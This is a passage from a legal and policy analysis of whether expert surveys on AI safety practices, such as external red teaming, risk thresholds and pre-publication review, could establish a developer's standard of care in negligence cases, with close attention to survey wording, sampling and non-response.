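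These findings support a duty of care only indirectly, because whether a developer owed a duty to the injured person is a question of law for the judge. Saeri and colleagues also combined three things in one score: whether an actor should lead efforts against a risk (obligation), whether it has the skills and resources to do so (capability), and how far it contributes to the harm (causal influence). AI experts do know about capability and causal influence, and a judge considering a duty in a new kind of case might well want to hear about both. But nobody can tell from a score of five which of the three the expert had in mind.

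The ratings for governments and regulators are a further reason for caution. Courts rarely order a regulator to compensate people for harm that someone else caused, yet these experts rated regulators about as responsible as developers. They were evidently considering who ought to act for the benefit of society, which is much broader than a duty to avoid injuring a particular claimant. The researchers acknowledge that disagreements about responsibility are largely normative, and that more data would not settle who should be liable.

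The study is most relevant to claims over criminal misuse. The English taskforce thinks such a claim may depend on whether the developer could and should have prevented the misuse. Malicious use is one of the areas where the experts most clearly agreed that general-purpose developers bear high responsibility. "Could" and "should" correspond closely to capability and obligation, so a future study that scored these separately would give a court useful evidence. Even then, a claimant would need other evidence of what the developer ought to have done, because Saeri and colleagues did not ask which precautions would work.

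The Delphi study may be more immediately useful on foreseeability, another element of negligence. On average, the experts gave a 21 per cent chance that weapons development and cyberattacks using AI would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if nobody took additional precautions, and 12 per cent if companies and governments made "pragmatic" efforts. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The researchers warn that people who volunteer for such a study may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. But a developer could hardly claim that, by late 2025, nobody in the field had foreseen a serious AI-assisted cyberattack.

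Its lawyers might answer with a much larger survey. According to *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, a team there asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?", and found that existential threats were not their main concern. This is weak evidence that such harm was unforeseeable, because a researcher can worry most about one danger while thinking another quite likely. The large sample also doesn't help establish the standard of care, because the question did not mention precautions.

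### What each survey measured

The 2023 survey measured endorsement of developers' safety practices, but later surveys mostly measured other things, and the endorsement they did record was not of those practices. For instance, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found that 96 per cent of their respondents wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, which is a rule for governments.

| Survey | Who answered | What the researchers asked | Practice, endorsement or minimum competence? |
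|---|---|---|---|
| Uuk and colleagues | 76 experts in five fields, six of them from industry | Would each of 27 measures reduce four kinds of risk, if legally required and well executed? | None; it measured expected effectiveness |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 experts from 37 countries | How severe are 24 risks, who is vulnerable to them and who is responsible for addressing them? | None; it measured views on risk and responsibility |
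| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | 111 US national security practitioners | How effective are testing and other safeguards, and which uses of AI should be off limits? | Endorsement, but of policies and limits on use; for testing, expected effectiveness |
| UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation | More than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries | What worries you most about AI? | None; it measured concerns |

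## Does the agreement hold when the questions become exact?

The surveys asked about broad principles, but a negligence claim is about what one developer did, or failed to do, with one model before one date. Recent lawsuits over ChatGPT show how specific the dispute can be. In August 2025 the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued the chatbot's developer, OpenAI. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), they allege that its chief executive, Sam Altman, brought forward the release of the model GPT-4o to compete with Google, and that this "made proper safety testing impossible". Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* also reports the allegation that he overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red teaming. The *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint* includes claims for negligence and strict product liability. In *Kristie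 Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), the claimant's lawyers allege that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing of GPT-4o into one week.

These are only allegations, but they imply that OpenAI did some testing. A court would have to decide whether a week was enough for that model, given what its makers knew in spring 2024.

### What "commission external red teams" leaves open

In 2023, 50 of 51 experts agreed that labs should "commission external red teams before deploying powerful models". The wording leaves developers a lot of freedom. An "external" red team could be independent specialists or members of the public whom the company pays by the hour, and "before" could mean three months before the release or the day before. A developer would have to commission the work but wouldn't have to act on the results.

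Real exercises vary in all these ways. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises that companies and others had described publicly. Some organisers chose specialists in fields such as national security and healthcare, others recruited crowdworkers or people attending a live event, and some used language models to attack other language models. The specialists usually had few limits on their time, while crowdworkers had a fixed period. Some crowdworkers kept repeating one kind of attack because it easily produced harmful answers, so dangers that take longer to provoke may have gone untested. Most testers used the model through an ordinary software interface, but some specialists also received a version without its safeguards. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) lists exercises with fewer than 100 testers and others with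 1,000 or more.

Practitioners disagree even about what red teaming is. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), contractors at outsourcing firms described it as simulating attacks to find technical risks. A risk management expert compared it to content moderation done in advance, to stop the model from producing harmful output.

Suppose two developers each hire 30 outside testers for a new chatbot.

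| What the statement leaves open | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Specialists in biology, cybersecurity and mental health | Crowdworkers with no special training |
| For how long | Ten weeks | One weekend |
| With what access | The finished product and a version without safeguards | The finished product only |
| What the findings can change | A serious fault stops the release until the company has fixed it | The launch date is already fixed |

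Both could truthfully tell a court that they commissioned an external red team before deployment. If the chatbot later encourages a user to harm himself, the claimant will have a much better case against Developer B, but the 2023 result will not help him make it. B's lawyers might even quote the result to show that their client followed a practice that 98 per cent of experts recommend.

Feffer and colleagues cite that result in their review, but they ask whether red teaming is concrete enough to write into regulations or is "a vague practice better suited to rallying than to rule-making". They propose questions for anyone planning an exercise, including how many testers come from outside, whether they have a time limit, what level of risk is acceptable and who is responsible for fixing the faults. A negligence trial would raise much the same questions.

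### The survey on thresholds

Researchers came closer to such details in a survey that the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, ran with the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Schuett and colleagues asked experts about thresholds, meaning points fixed in advance beyond which a developer should take extra precautions. An exact threshold would be useful in court because a judge could see whether the developer had crossed it. Aviation has such thresholds. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* explains that American regulators cap the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing at one in a billion per flight hour.

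The researchers invited 379 experts, 268 from the OECD's network and 111 AI researchers from outside it. Between mid-September and mid-October 2024, 166 of them (43.8 per cent) took part. They rated 98 statements on the 2023 survey's scale of −2 to 2. Every question was optional, and the number of answers fell from about 160 for the first group of statements to about 113 for the last.

The survey covered four main types of threshold. A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm. A capability threshold specifies a capability and the safeguards that would be adequate for it. A red line marks a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. A training compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train the model.

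Experts agreed most strongly on the general qualities of a good threshold, and usually agreed less on how to set one or what should follow from it.

| General statement | Mean | More exact statement | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify whether a model exceeds a threshold | 1.56 | Third-party auditors, accredited or not, should do the verifying | 0.46 |
| Explicit arguments should justify thresholds | 1.42 | Risk thresholds should rest on cost-benefit analysis or similar methods | 0.59 |
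| There should be a level above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 | There should be a single risk threshold for unacceptable risks | −0.67 |
| If a model exceeds a risk threshold, the company should examine it further before deployment | 1.49 | Because risk estimates are unreliable, exceeding a risk threshold should not be part of a strict decision rule | 0.00 |

Detail did not always reduce support. The statement on verification specified accredited third parties and still had a mean score of 1.28. An exact statement tends to name one option among several, so people who support the principle may split between the options. Expert opinion, the practice of other industries and cost-benefit analysis all scored about 0.6 as ways of setting risk thresholds, and no method was a clear favourite.

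The answers about the number of thresholds are harder to explain. Experts favoured setting a level above which risk is unacceptable (mean score 1.25) and another below which it is broadly acceptable (0.91). But a third statement, for two tiers, "one for unacceptable and one for broadly acceptable risks", had a mean score of 0.02. Some respondents may have wanted more than two tiers, but that option scored only 0.50. A lawyer could cite the first two results to argue that experts support a two-tier system, and an opponent could dispute this by citing the third.

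Many experts had no opinion on these details. When asked whether there should be at least two tiers of training compute thresholds, 24.2 per cent neither agreed nor disagreed and another 13.7 per cent did not know. The true share without an opinion may be about half, because the researchers seem to have divided by 161 people although at most 120 answered that group of questions. Numerical thresholds, or at least numerical ranges, would be easier for a court to apply, but 32.2 per cent neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should take this form. In 2023, none of the 51 respondents chose "neither agree nor disagree" on red teaming.

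Schuett and colleagues describe participants as "divided" on several of these questions, which may suggest more conflict than there was. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers spread, was at most 0.97 for any statement. It would have been about 1 if half the experts had somewhat agreed with a statement and half had somewhat disagreed. Most experts held mild views or were undecided, and there were few signs of two firmly opposed camps. This would make the survey less useful to a defendant relying on the Bolam test, because undecided experts do not count towards a body of opinion.

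Responses also differed by sector. Private-sector respondents leaned slightly against using training compute to identify models that need further scrutiny (−0.17), whereas the others favoured it (0.79). In 2023 the researchers had found no significant difference between sectors on any individual practice, although with 51 respondents they could easily have missed one.

For a court, the most important detail may be what a developer should do after its model crosses a threshold. The researchers conclude that experts agreed on disclosing the breach and informing key stakeholders, but not on other measures. An OECD (2025) summary of a meeting about the preliminary results also mentions disagreement on this point. The scores, however, show more agreement. Experts supported additional safeguards when a model exceeds a capability threshold (1.23) and a pause when it crosses a red line (1.27). Both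 scored higher than public disclosure (0.81).

But "additional safeguards" is as vague as "external red teams", and the same experts agreed that it was still unclear which safeguards would be adequate for which capabilities (1.13). A developer accused of doing too little in late 2024 could use this result to argue that the field itself did not know how much was enough. The claimant might answer that uncertainty is a reason for more caution, and the experts did agree that thresholds should allow for uncertainty, for example by adding safety margins (1.38).

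The OECD and Britain's AI Security Institute brought experts together at the AI Action Summit in early 2025, and their list of open questions still included what to do when a model crosses a threshold. In July 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues) found that companies' published capability thresholds differed substantially, which makes it hard for outsiders to verify whether a model has crossed one. External verification was the quality experts had supported most strongly two years earlier.

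### Statements that are easy to agree with

Some of the agreement may come from the question format. Both surveys by Schuett and colleagues asked people to agree or disagree with statements, which can produce agreement bias, a tendency to agree whatever the statement. Hill and Roberts tested for this bias in the American public by randomly giving people opposite versions of the same questions, and found that it made false beliefs look more common than they were (*Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, 2023).

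All 50 statements in the 2023 survey of safety practices recommended a precaution, so a tendency to say yes would have raised every score without being detected. But Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* notes that this tendency is stronger among people with less education and information, so it is probably weaker among AI experts. The survey on thresholds supports this, because its respondents firmly rejected the idea that AI companies alone should set thresholds (−1.43). Agreement bias might have slightly raised support for red teaming in 2023, but it is unlikely to explain a result of 50 out of 51.

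The 2023 statements mention no drawbacks, and that probably matters more. In January 2003, Pew Research Center found that 68 per cent of Americans favoured military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule. When the question added that American forces might suffer thousands of casualties, support fell to 43 per cent. Delaying a product is much less serious than going to war, but the result supports the first Unjournal evaluator's doubt about whether experts would still favour red teaming if it held up a release.

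One statement about thresholds did mention cost. It said that, when a risk is neither unacceptable nor broadly acceptable, companies should add safeguards "unless their costs are grossly disproportionate to their benefits". This is closer to the weighing a court does in an ordinary negligence case. The mean response was 0.90, just below "somewhat agree". On average, experts still supported precautions when the statement mentioned cost, but they had to decide for themselves what counts as grossly disproportionate.

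A list can also suggest answers to respondents. After the 2008 presidential election, Pew asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. When the economy was on a list of options, 58 per cent chose it, but only 35 per cent named it when answering in their own words. Similarly, the experts in 2023 endorsed precautions that the researchers had already written down. That is good evidence that they approved of outside red teams, but weaker evidence that they would have thought of them first if a lawyer had asked what a careful developer does.

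Many of the 2023 statements contained qualifiers that made them hard to reject. According to these statements, labs should set "appropriate" safety restrictions, take "adequate" measures against espionage and pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities. Few people would oppose appropriate restrictions, but respondents who all agreed with the statement could still differ on which restrictions are appropriate, and that is likely to be the point in dispute in a lawsuit.

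The statement about application programming interfaces (APIs) was softer still. An API lets customers use a model over the internet while the developer keeps control of it. Most statements said that labs "should" do something, but this one said that they "should strongly consider" releasing powerful models only through an API. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that mean agreement, which was 1.2, might have been lower with firmer wording. A developer could satisfy the statement by discussing the idea at a meeting, rejecting it and letting anyone download the model.

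### How much wording can change an expert's answer

The largest survey of AI researchers suggests that wording affects even experts' answers considerably, at least for forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (*Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, 2025), reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people with recent papers at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The survey often gave different random groups different versions of a question.

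In one version of the question, the researchers asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In another, they asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both times they told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. The combined forecasts gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. These dates are 69 years apart, though the two events ought to happen at about the same time, since a machine that can do every task in a job better than a person can presumably do the job.

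Wording may not fully explain the difference. Grace and colleagues point out that only the question about tasks included the assumption that no major disruption would interrupt science. Respondents asked about occupations had first made forecasts for particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, which may have reminded them of practical difficulties. Respondents may also have thought that an occupation involves more than its tasks. But the gap was more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys too, so it was not limited to one sample.

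A second comparison is cleaner because it tests two ways of asking about the same event. The researchers asked some respondents for the year by which an event would have a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of happening. They gave others fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and asked for the probability that it would happen within each. For machines that outperform people at every task, changing the form of the question doubled the time to the 50 per cent point, from 17 years in the first group to 34 in the second.

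Wording may affect opinions about safety practices less than it affects these forecasts. Most researchers have little experience of estimating when machines will surpass people at everything, whereas many of the experts in the 2023 practice survey worked on red teaming or similar precautions. Still, the forecasts show that even experts' answers can depend on how a question is asked. Each side in a lawsuit could survey well-qualified experts and get very different results, so a judge would need to read the questionnaires as well as the percentages.

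### Doing nothing and doing too little

A claimant can reply that disagreement over details doesn't matter when the developer did nothing at all. Experts may differ on how long outside testers need or what access they should have, but a company that releases a powerful model without letting any outsider test it has not commissioned a red team under any definition. It can't claim that the 50 experts who endorsed the practice had some other version in mind. The argument is stronger if the company also omitted risk assessment, dangerous capability evaluations and audits, because it would then have to explain away several survey results of the same kind.

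This reply is sound but limited. It shows that the developer ignored a precaution that experts almost unanimously recommended, and under ordinary negligence a jury could give that considerable weight. But the statement did not specify how powerful a model must be or when labs should adopt the practice, and experts can endorse a precaution without thinking it incompetent to omit it. A developer relying on Bolam would also have difficulty, because it would need experts who accept a release without outside testing, and the survey suggests that it would have to find them mostly among people who recommend such testing.

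The reply loses most of its force once the developer has done something. Developer B did commission a red team, although it used crowdworkers and lasted a single weekend. A judge might decide that the exercise was so slight that it hardly counted, but the 2023 survey does not show how thorough a red team must be to count. The allegations against OpenAI raise the same problem. If the company did compress months of testing into a week, the claimants will need witnesses who can say what a competent developer would have tested in the remaining months, and whether those tests would have revealed the danger.

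## Whom do the respondents speak for?

In 2023, 50 of 51 respondents (98 per cent) supported external red teams. A lawyer who wants to use that figure in a negligence case has to argue that the 51 represent everyone the researchers invited, and that the people invited represent the profession whose opinion counts in law. Even if everyone invited had answered, it would be uncertain whether they represented the profession.

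### Lists, samples and people who don't reply

Researchers who want the opinion of a large group usually start with a sampling frame, the list of people from whom they draw respondents. If the list covers the whole group and they pick names at random, they can calculate how far chance is likely to have moved the result. This is fairly easy with doctors, because regulators keep registers of them, but nobody keeps a register of people who build AI models. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers. The survey team found no ready-made list, so they built one from the names on papers in a public archive.

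Schuett and colleagues chose the sample for their 2023 survey of safety practices by judgment rather than at random. They picked sectors, then organisations within each sector, then people within each organisation, and finally added some experts from elsewhere. They also considered who was available and willing. A purposive sample like this can be a sensible way to find people who know a subject, but the usual margin of error doesn't apply to it. The paper gives 95 per cent confidence intervals around its mean scores. These account for chance in a random draw but not for the seven authors' judgment about whom to invite, so a lawyer who presented them as the range within which the profession's opinion lies would be mistaken.

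The response rate is the share of invited people who answer. The 2023 survey's rate was high, at 55.4 per cent. AI Impacts' *FAQ* cites an analysis of 199 surveys with a median rate of 26 per cent, and notes that rates tend to fall as the list of invitees grows. AI Impacts' own survey of 2,778 AI researchers, on when machines will surpass people, had a rate of 15 per cent. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6 per cent, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire. Only 5.3 per cent of the 99,516 people they invited finished it, and after exclusions they analysed answers from 4.3 per cent.

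A low response rate matters mainly when the people who don't answer think differently from those who do. This is called non-response bias, and a larger sample does not remove it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes two people who did not take part in the AI Impacts survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them assumed the viewpoint of people who fear that AI will destroy humanity. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she doesn't usually answer requests for work from strangers. Dietterich's refusal is more worrying because his reason for declining was connected to his opinion.

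AI Impacts tried to limit this bias by keeping the invitation vague, paying respondents and sending many reminders, and it looked for signs of bias afterwards. Women took part at about two-thirds of the overall rate. However, respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same median probability of human extinction or a similar disaster as the whole sample, 5 per cent, so people with a special interest in the danger did not produce that figure. Checks like these can make serious bias less likely, but they can't show what the people who never answered think.

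### What the silent experts could change

More than a decade ago, two Oxford philosophers surveyed the 100 most-cited researchers in AI. In their invitation, they acknowledged that the results would reflect researchers' actual views only "if we get nearly everybody to express their opinion" (reproduced in Bostrom and Müller 2025, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*). A calculation using the 2023 survey shows why this concerned them.

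Schuett and colleagues invited 92 people, and 41 did not answer. If none of the 41 would have endorsed external red teams, support would be 50 out of 92, or 54 per cent. If all of them would have, it would be 91 out of 92, or 99 per cent. Narrowing this range from the survey alone requires some assumption about the 41. The same calculation for other practices gives the following results.

| Practice | Endorsed by | Gave no answer | Lowest possible support among the 92 | Highest possible support |
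|---|---|---|---|---|
| External red teaming | 50 of 51 | 41 | 54% | 99% |
| Staged release | 47 of 51 | 41 | 51% | 96% |
| Not deploying models far more capable than existing ones | 21 of 37 | 55 | 23% | 83% |
| Notifying other labs before deployment | 16 of 38 | 54 | 17% | 76% |

The people who did not respond are unlikely to have all supported or all opposed outside red teams. The researchers chose all 92 people for their knowledge of AI safety and governance, so it would be surprising if every non-respondent opposed a precaution that nearly every respondent supported. If half of the non-respondents agreed with it, support among all 92 would be about 77 per cent. A claimant can therefore safely say that most of the invited experts favoured outside red teams, but to say that nearly all did is to assume what the non-respondents thought.

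The ranges for the last two practices are wider because those statements were optional. This weakens the developer's argument about large jumps in capability, which relied on the 16 people who did not endorse the statement opposing such jumps. If most of the 55 people who did not rate the statement would have endorsed it, those 16 were a small minority of the list. A small minority might still be enough under the Bolam test, but the developer's lawyers could not claim that expert opinion was evenly split.

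These calculations also take the list of 92 as given, although the survey team chose the names and admits that it probably missed some leading experts. If another team had replaced half the names with engineers who doubted the value of outside testing, the result would have been quite different, even if all 92 had replied.

### Which group are the developer's peers?

American courts have met a similar difficulty with forensic evidence. Some states admit scientific evidence under the general acceptance test, in which a judge asks whether the relevant scientific community accepts a method. In the New York case *People v Ross* (Newbauer, 2020), two defendants wanted to keep out testimony that shell casings from a crime scene matched a gun from their car. Trained firearms examiners accepted the method, while specialists in statistics, psychology and research design thought it had no proper scientific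 basis. Judge Newbauer observed that the answer apparently depended on which disciplines made up the "relevant scientific community". She counted both groups and allowed some of the testimony, to the extent that they agreed sufficiently.

A survey of only the examiners would presumably have found overwhelming acceptance, while a survey of the statisticians would have found very little. The case concerned the admission of evidence, not negligence, but a court that wants to know what an AI developer's peers think would also have to choose which group to count as peers, and there are at least four candidates.

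The staff who decide on releases at frontier developers match the defendant most closely. They know what a delay costs, what testers can find in a month and what information was available before a launch. The Bolam test and the 2024 Restatement both refer to people in the defendant's own line of work, so they seem to favour this group. However, the group is very small, and its members would be judging conduct that their own companies might share. Researchers have not surveyed it separately either. Twenty-five of the 2023 respondents worked at AGI labs, but Schuett and colleagues did not record whether they had any say over releases. A scientist who designs safety tests at a large laboratory may never have influenced a launch date.

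Safety researchers know more than most people about how models can cause harm and how to test for it. The objection to relying on them is that many probably entered the field because they were already worried. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) asked 111 AI experts to rate statements from one (strongly disagree) to five (strongly agree). On the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. A court that consulted only safety researchers would therefore get a much more alarmed view of the risks than one that consulted people in industry.

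But those averages come from very few people. The ones for safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven answered, and Field recruited most of the safety researchers through a single fellowship. The groups were also much closer on the statement that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Safety researchers averaged 2.14, academics 2.29 and people in industry 1.86, so the industry group rejected it most firmly. The value of precautions is usually the more relevant subject in a negligence case, and these groups hardly differed on it.

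The third candidate is machine-learning researchers in general. They are numerous, most do not work for a frontier developer, and they understand how models learn and fail. A court might regard them as the group closest to the AI profession as a whole. Yet many have never had to decide whether a powerful model was ready for public release. The University College London sample included scientists from other fields who use AI tools, and social scientists who study the technology.

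Field also found that 33 per cent of respondents had at most heard of the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. The figure was 58 per cent for scalable oversight, which concerns how people can supervise systems whose work they find hard to check. These questions tested knowledge of theoretical terms, and Field did not ask about red teaming or staged release. An engineer can be ignorant of all the terms and still know a good deal about testing software before release, which weakens any argument a developer could make from these results that such respondents are not its peers.

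Risk specialists from industries such as aviation and nuclear power would bring long experience of deciding when a dangerous system has had enough testing. An argument by the law professor Faigman (2022) in *The Field of Firearms Forensics is Flawed* supports consulting them. He compares firearms examiners to nurses. A nurse gives the vaccine, but someone who wants to know whether it works should ask the scientists who understand how it was made and tested. Similarly, people who release AI models may be poor judges of their own testing.

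Aviation and nuclear specialists are not members of the defendant's profession, and they may not know what is possible with a language model. An engineer can list the ways a valve fails much more completely than anyone can list the requests users will make of a chatbot. The specialists' opinion would carry little weight as evidence of what AI developers accept as proper. It could carry much more under ordinary negligence or the Bolitho qualification, which allow a court to find fault with a whole industry.

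The 2023 survey mixed lab employees with academics and policy specialists, so its 98 per cent figure does not represent the opinion of any one of these four groups. Mixing them was reasonable for researchers looking for ideas with wide support, but a court would find it awkward.

### The same practice in two populations

Two quite different groups have rated one of the practices, reviewing research for possible harms before publication. In 2023, 98 per cent of respondents endorsed the statement "Before publishing research, AGI labs should conduct an internal review to assess potential harms." Zhang and colleagues surveyed conference authors in 2019, and 59 per cent of the 373 who answered the question endorsed the practice (20 per cent strongly agreed and 39 per cent somewhat agreed). A third disagreed, and 6 per cent did not know.

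The gap is 39 percentage points, and the difference in strength of feeling is at least as large. The mean score in 2023 was 1.7 out of a maximum of 2, so more than 60 per cent of respondents must have strongly agreed.

Some of this is probably due to wording. Zhang and colleagues described a more definite procedure, with a discussion of about an hour, and raised costs for respondents to weigh. Their question also covered universities, so many of the 2019 respondents were considering an extra step before they could publish their own work. The academics and think-tank staff who answered in 2023 were recommending one for companies, and it is easier to favour a requirement that applies to someone else.

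Another difference probably had the opposite effect, narrowing the gap. The 2019 question had no neutral option, so respondents without a firm view had to lean one way or the other or say that they did not know. Some of the 39 per cent who somewhat agreed would probably have chosen a neutral option if there had been one.

The date of a survey may matter too. Zhang and colleagues warned that norms about publishing AI research were still changing, and by spring 2023 chatbots had made the possible harms of AI much easier to imagine.

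Nobody asked both groups the same question at the same time, so the 39 points cannot be divided exactly between these causes. In Pew's experiment, adding a mention of casualties to the question cut American support for war in Iraq by 25 points. A wording effect that large would account for nearly two-thirds of the gap, and a change in opinion since 2019 could, in principle, account for the rest.

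There is some evidence that the 2023 respondents do not speak for the wider field. Support for review rose with familiarity with AI safety in the 2019 survey, where everyone answered the same question in the same few weeks. The 2023 researchers had chosen people who were very familiar with AI safety, so at least part of the gap between the surveys probably comes from who answered. Learning about AI safety may persuade people that review is worthwhile, or people who already favour caution may be more likely to read about it.

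Non-response adds further doubt. Only 17 per cent of the 3,030 people whom Zhang and colleagues contacted took part, and they had published less, or had fewer citations, than those who did not. If the 59 per cent held for all 524 participants, support among everyone contacted could be from 10 to 93 per cent. That range overlaps with the 54 to 99 per cent for the experts invited in 2023, so these figures alone cannot prove that the two groups disagreed. For the groups to have agreed, however, those who did not respond would need to have held very unusual views.

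### The wider field and its best-known voices

In May 2023, many of the best-known people in AI signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation contrasts warnings like this with the answers of ordinary researchers in the University College London survey of June and July 2024. O'Donovan and colleagues asked respondents what one thing about AI worried them most, and 3,718 wrote an answer. Only 3.4 per cent named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use (10.6 per cent), followed by misuse (9.9 per cent), misinformation (8.8 per cent) and job losses (7.1 per cent).

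Eighty-seven per cent of respondents thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9 per cent thought the risks were greater. O'Donovan and colleagues see these results as a corrective to a public debate dominated by a few powerful voices. A developer's lawyer could similarly use them to suggest that experts who call for elaborate precautions are a vocal minority.

No single worry was shared by close to a majority of respondents, so a low figure for any one of them is less striking than it looks. The most common worry, malicious use, is also one of the main dangers that developers look for in dangerous capability evaluations. A researcher who dismisses talk of extinction may still want a company to check whether its model helps criminals. Two-thirds of respondents also agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their real-world effects, which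 suggests that the profession does not want developers left alone.

The wider field does seem to differ from the 2023 panel on one practice, though. Most of the University College London respondents thought that advanced AI models should be open-source, which usually means that anyone can download and modify them. Most of the 2023 panel wanted labs to keep powerful models closed unless they could show that opening them was safe enough, and only seven of the 51 disagreed. These views are compatible if a model is safe, and O'Donovan and colleagues did not define "open-source". Still, if someone used a downloaded model to cause harm, a claimant suing the developer would want to cite the panel of 51, while the developer would want to cite the survey of 4,260 researchers.

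The larger survey's 4,260 answers would probably impress a jury, but they give less protection against non-response bias. O'Donovan and colleagues say that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer. They found that 87 per cent of respondents were content with the balance of benefits and risks, but the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 4 per cent, if all the non-respondents disagreed, to 99 per cent, if they all agreed. On this worst-case measure, 51 answers from a list of 92 are more informative about the list than 4,260 from a list of nearly 100,000. But O'Donovan and colleagues drew their list at random from a much wider group, so their own acquaintances had less influence on it, although they invited people only in English.

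The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the first report on the same survey, lists as its first finding that researchers "do not speak with one voice". If a lawyer claims to know what "AI experts" think without saying which ones, the other side is likely to quote this finding.

### Why a chosen panel may be better

Schuett and colleagues could answer much of this criticism by saying that they wanted the opinion of people who knew about safety and governance at the most advanced companies, not of AI researchers in general. In a field this small, a random sample of conference authors would mostly add people who know less about the subject.

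Courts also tend to value relevant experience over numbers. A judge deciding whether a brain surgeon operated competently would rather hear from two brain surgeons than see a poll of 4,000 doctors, most of whom have never performed brain surgery. The 51 respondents can probably judge whether an outside red team is likely to find a dangerous fault better than a much larger sample of people who have never worked with such a team.

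This is a good reason to prefer specialists, but it does not show that these were the right specialists. The comparison with surgeons works because surgeons qualify through training and examinations that other people control. In AI safety, the researchers had to decide who qualified, and they did so partly by the relevance of people's publications. Someone who thinks most of the proposed precautions are pointless is less likely to have published about them, so a panel chosen this way may be knowledgeable and still leave out competent developers who disagree.

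A judge could partly check the selection, because 33 of the 51 respondents let the researchers publish their names. The named respondents include well-known researchers and senior people at think tanks, and opposing lawyers could argue about whether each is a peer of the defendant. The lawyers could not do this for the other 18, who remained anonymous.

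## How do employers and sponsors affect the answers?

Twenty-five of the 51 respondents to Schuett and colleagues' 2023 survey worked at AGI labs, so they were saying what their own employers ought to do. Of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named, 11 listed Google DeepMind as their affiliation, one listed Anthropic, and none listed OpenAI, Microsoft or Meta. The other 13 lab employees stayed anonymous or left out their employer. Some of them may have worked at those three companies, but a claimant suing OpenAI could not use the list to prove that any OpenAI employee took part. If most of the 13 also came from Google DeepMind, the survey's "industry" opinion is largely that of Google DeepMind's staff.

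The 2024 survey by Uuk and colleagues has the opposite problem, as only 7.9 per cent of its respondents worked in industry, compared with 17.2 per cent of the people invited. By those figures, about one in nine of the invited industry experts took part, against more than one in four of everyone else. The researchers suggest that academics and non-profit staff may worry more about AI than people in industry do, and that the survey may have missed practical knowledge of what is feasible.

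### Did lab employees agree more than everyone else?

Schuett and colleagues report that lab employees agreed more strongly with the survey's 50 statements than academics and civil society respondents did. On a scale from −2 to 2, lab employees had a mean score of 1.54, compared with 1.36 for the 13 respondents from civil society (think tanks and non-profit organisations) and 1.16 for the 13 academics. Both differences were statistically significant, but the researchers found no significant difference between sectors on any single practice.

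The evidence for the overall gap is weaker than it looks because the test compared ratings rather than people. The 25 lab employees gave more than 1,000 ratings. An employee inclined to agree with everything might contribute 45 of these, which the test would treat as 45 independent observations. A few such employees could make the gap statistically significant.

The paper's results for individual practices don't show the gap either. The mean across all 50 practices is about 1.4 for both lab employees and everyone else. Academics alone average about 1.45, well above the reported 1.16. These results cover 11 academics instead of 13, but two people could hardly make that much difference. It seems safest to assume that lab employees agreed about as strongly as the others.

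### Admission or approval?

A claimant would present this agreement as an admission, because people don't usually recommend expensive duties for their own employer unless they think the duties are justified. Courts have long given extra weight to statements against the speaker's interest.

The less flattering explanation is that the survey was partly circular, since some of its statements came from what labs already did or planned. An employee whose employer already commissions red teaming can approve of it without asking the employer to change anything.

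One way to test these explanations is to compare lab employees with everyone else, practice by practice.

| Practice | Lab employees (mean) | Everyone else (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability evaluations | 1.92 | 1.91 |
| Third-party audits of models | 1.80 | 1.82 |
| External red teaming | 1.76 | 1.73 |
| Pausing development if a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 1.36 | 1.91 |
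| Registering large training runs with a state actor | 0.87 | 1.32 |
| Notifying a state actor before deployment | 0.55 | 1.23 |
| Publishing results of internal risk assessments | 1.65 | 1.17 |
| A board committee on risk | 1.61 | 1.08 |
| Letting researchers from other labs scrutinise models before deployment | 1.22 | 0.25 |

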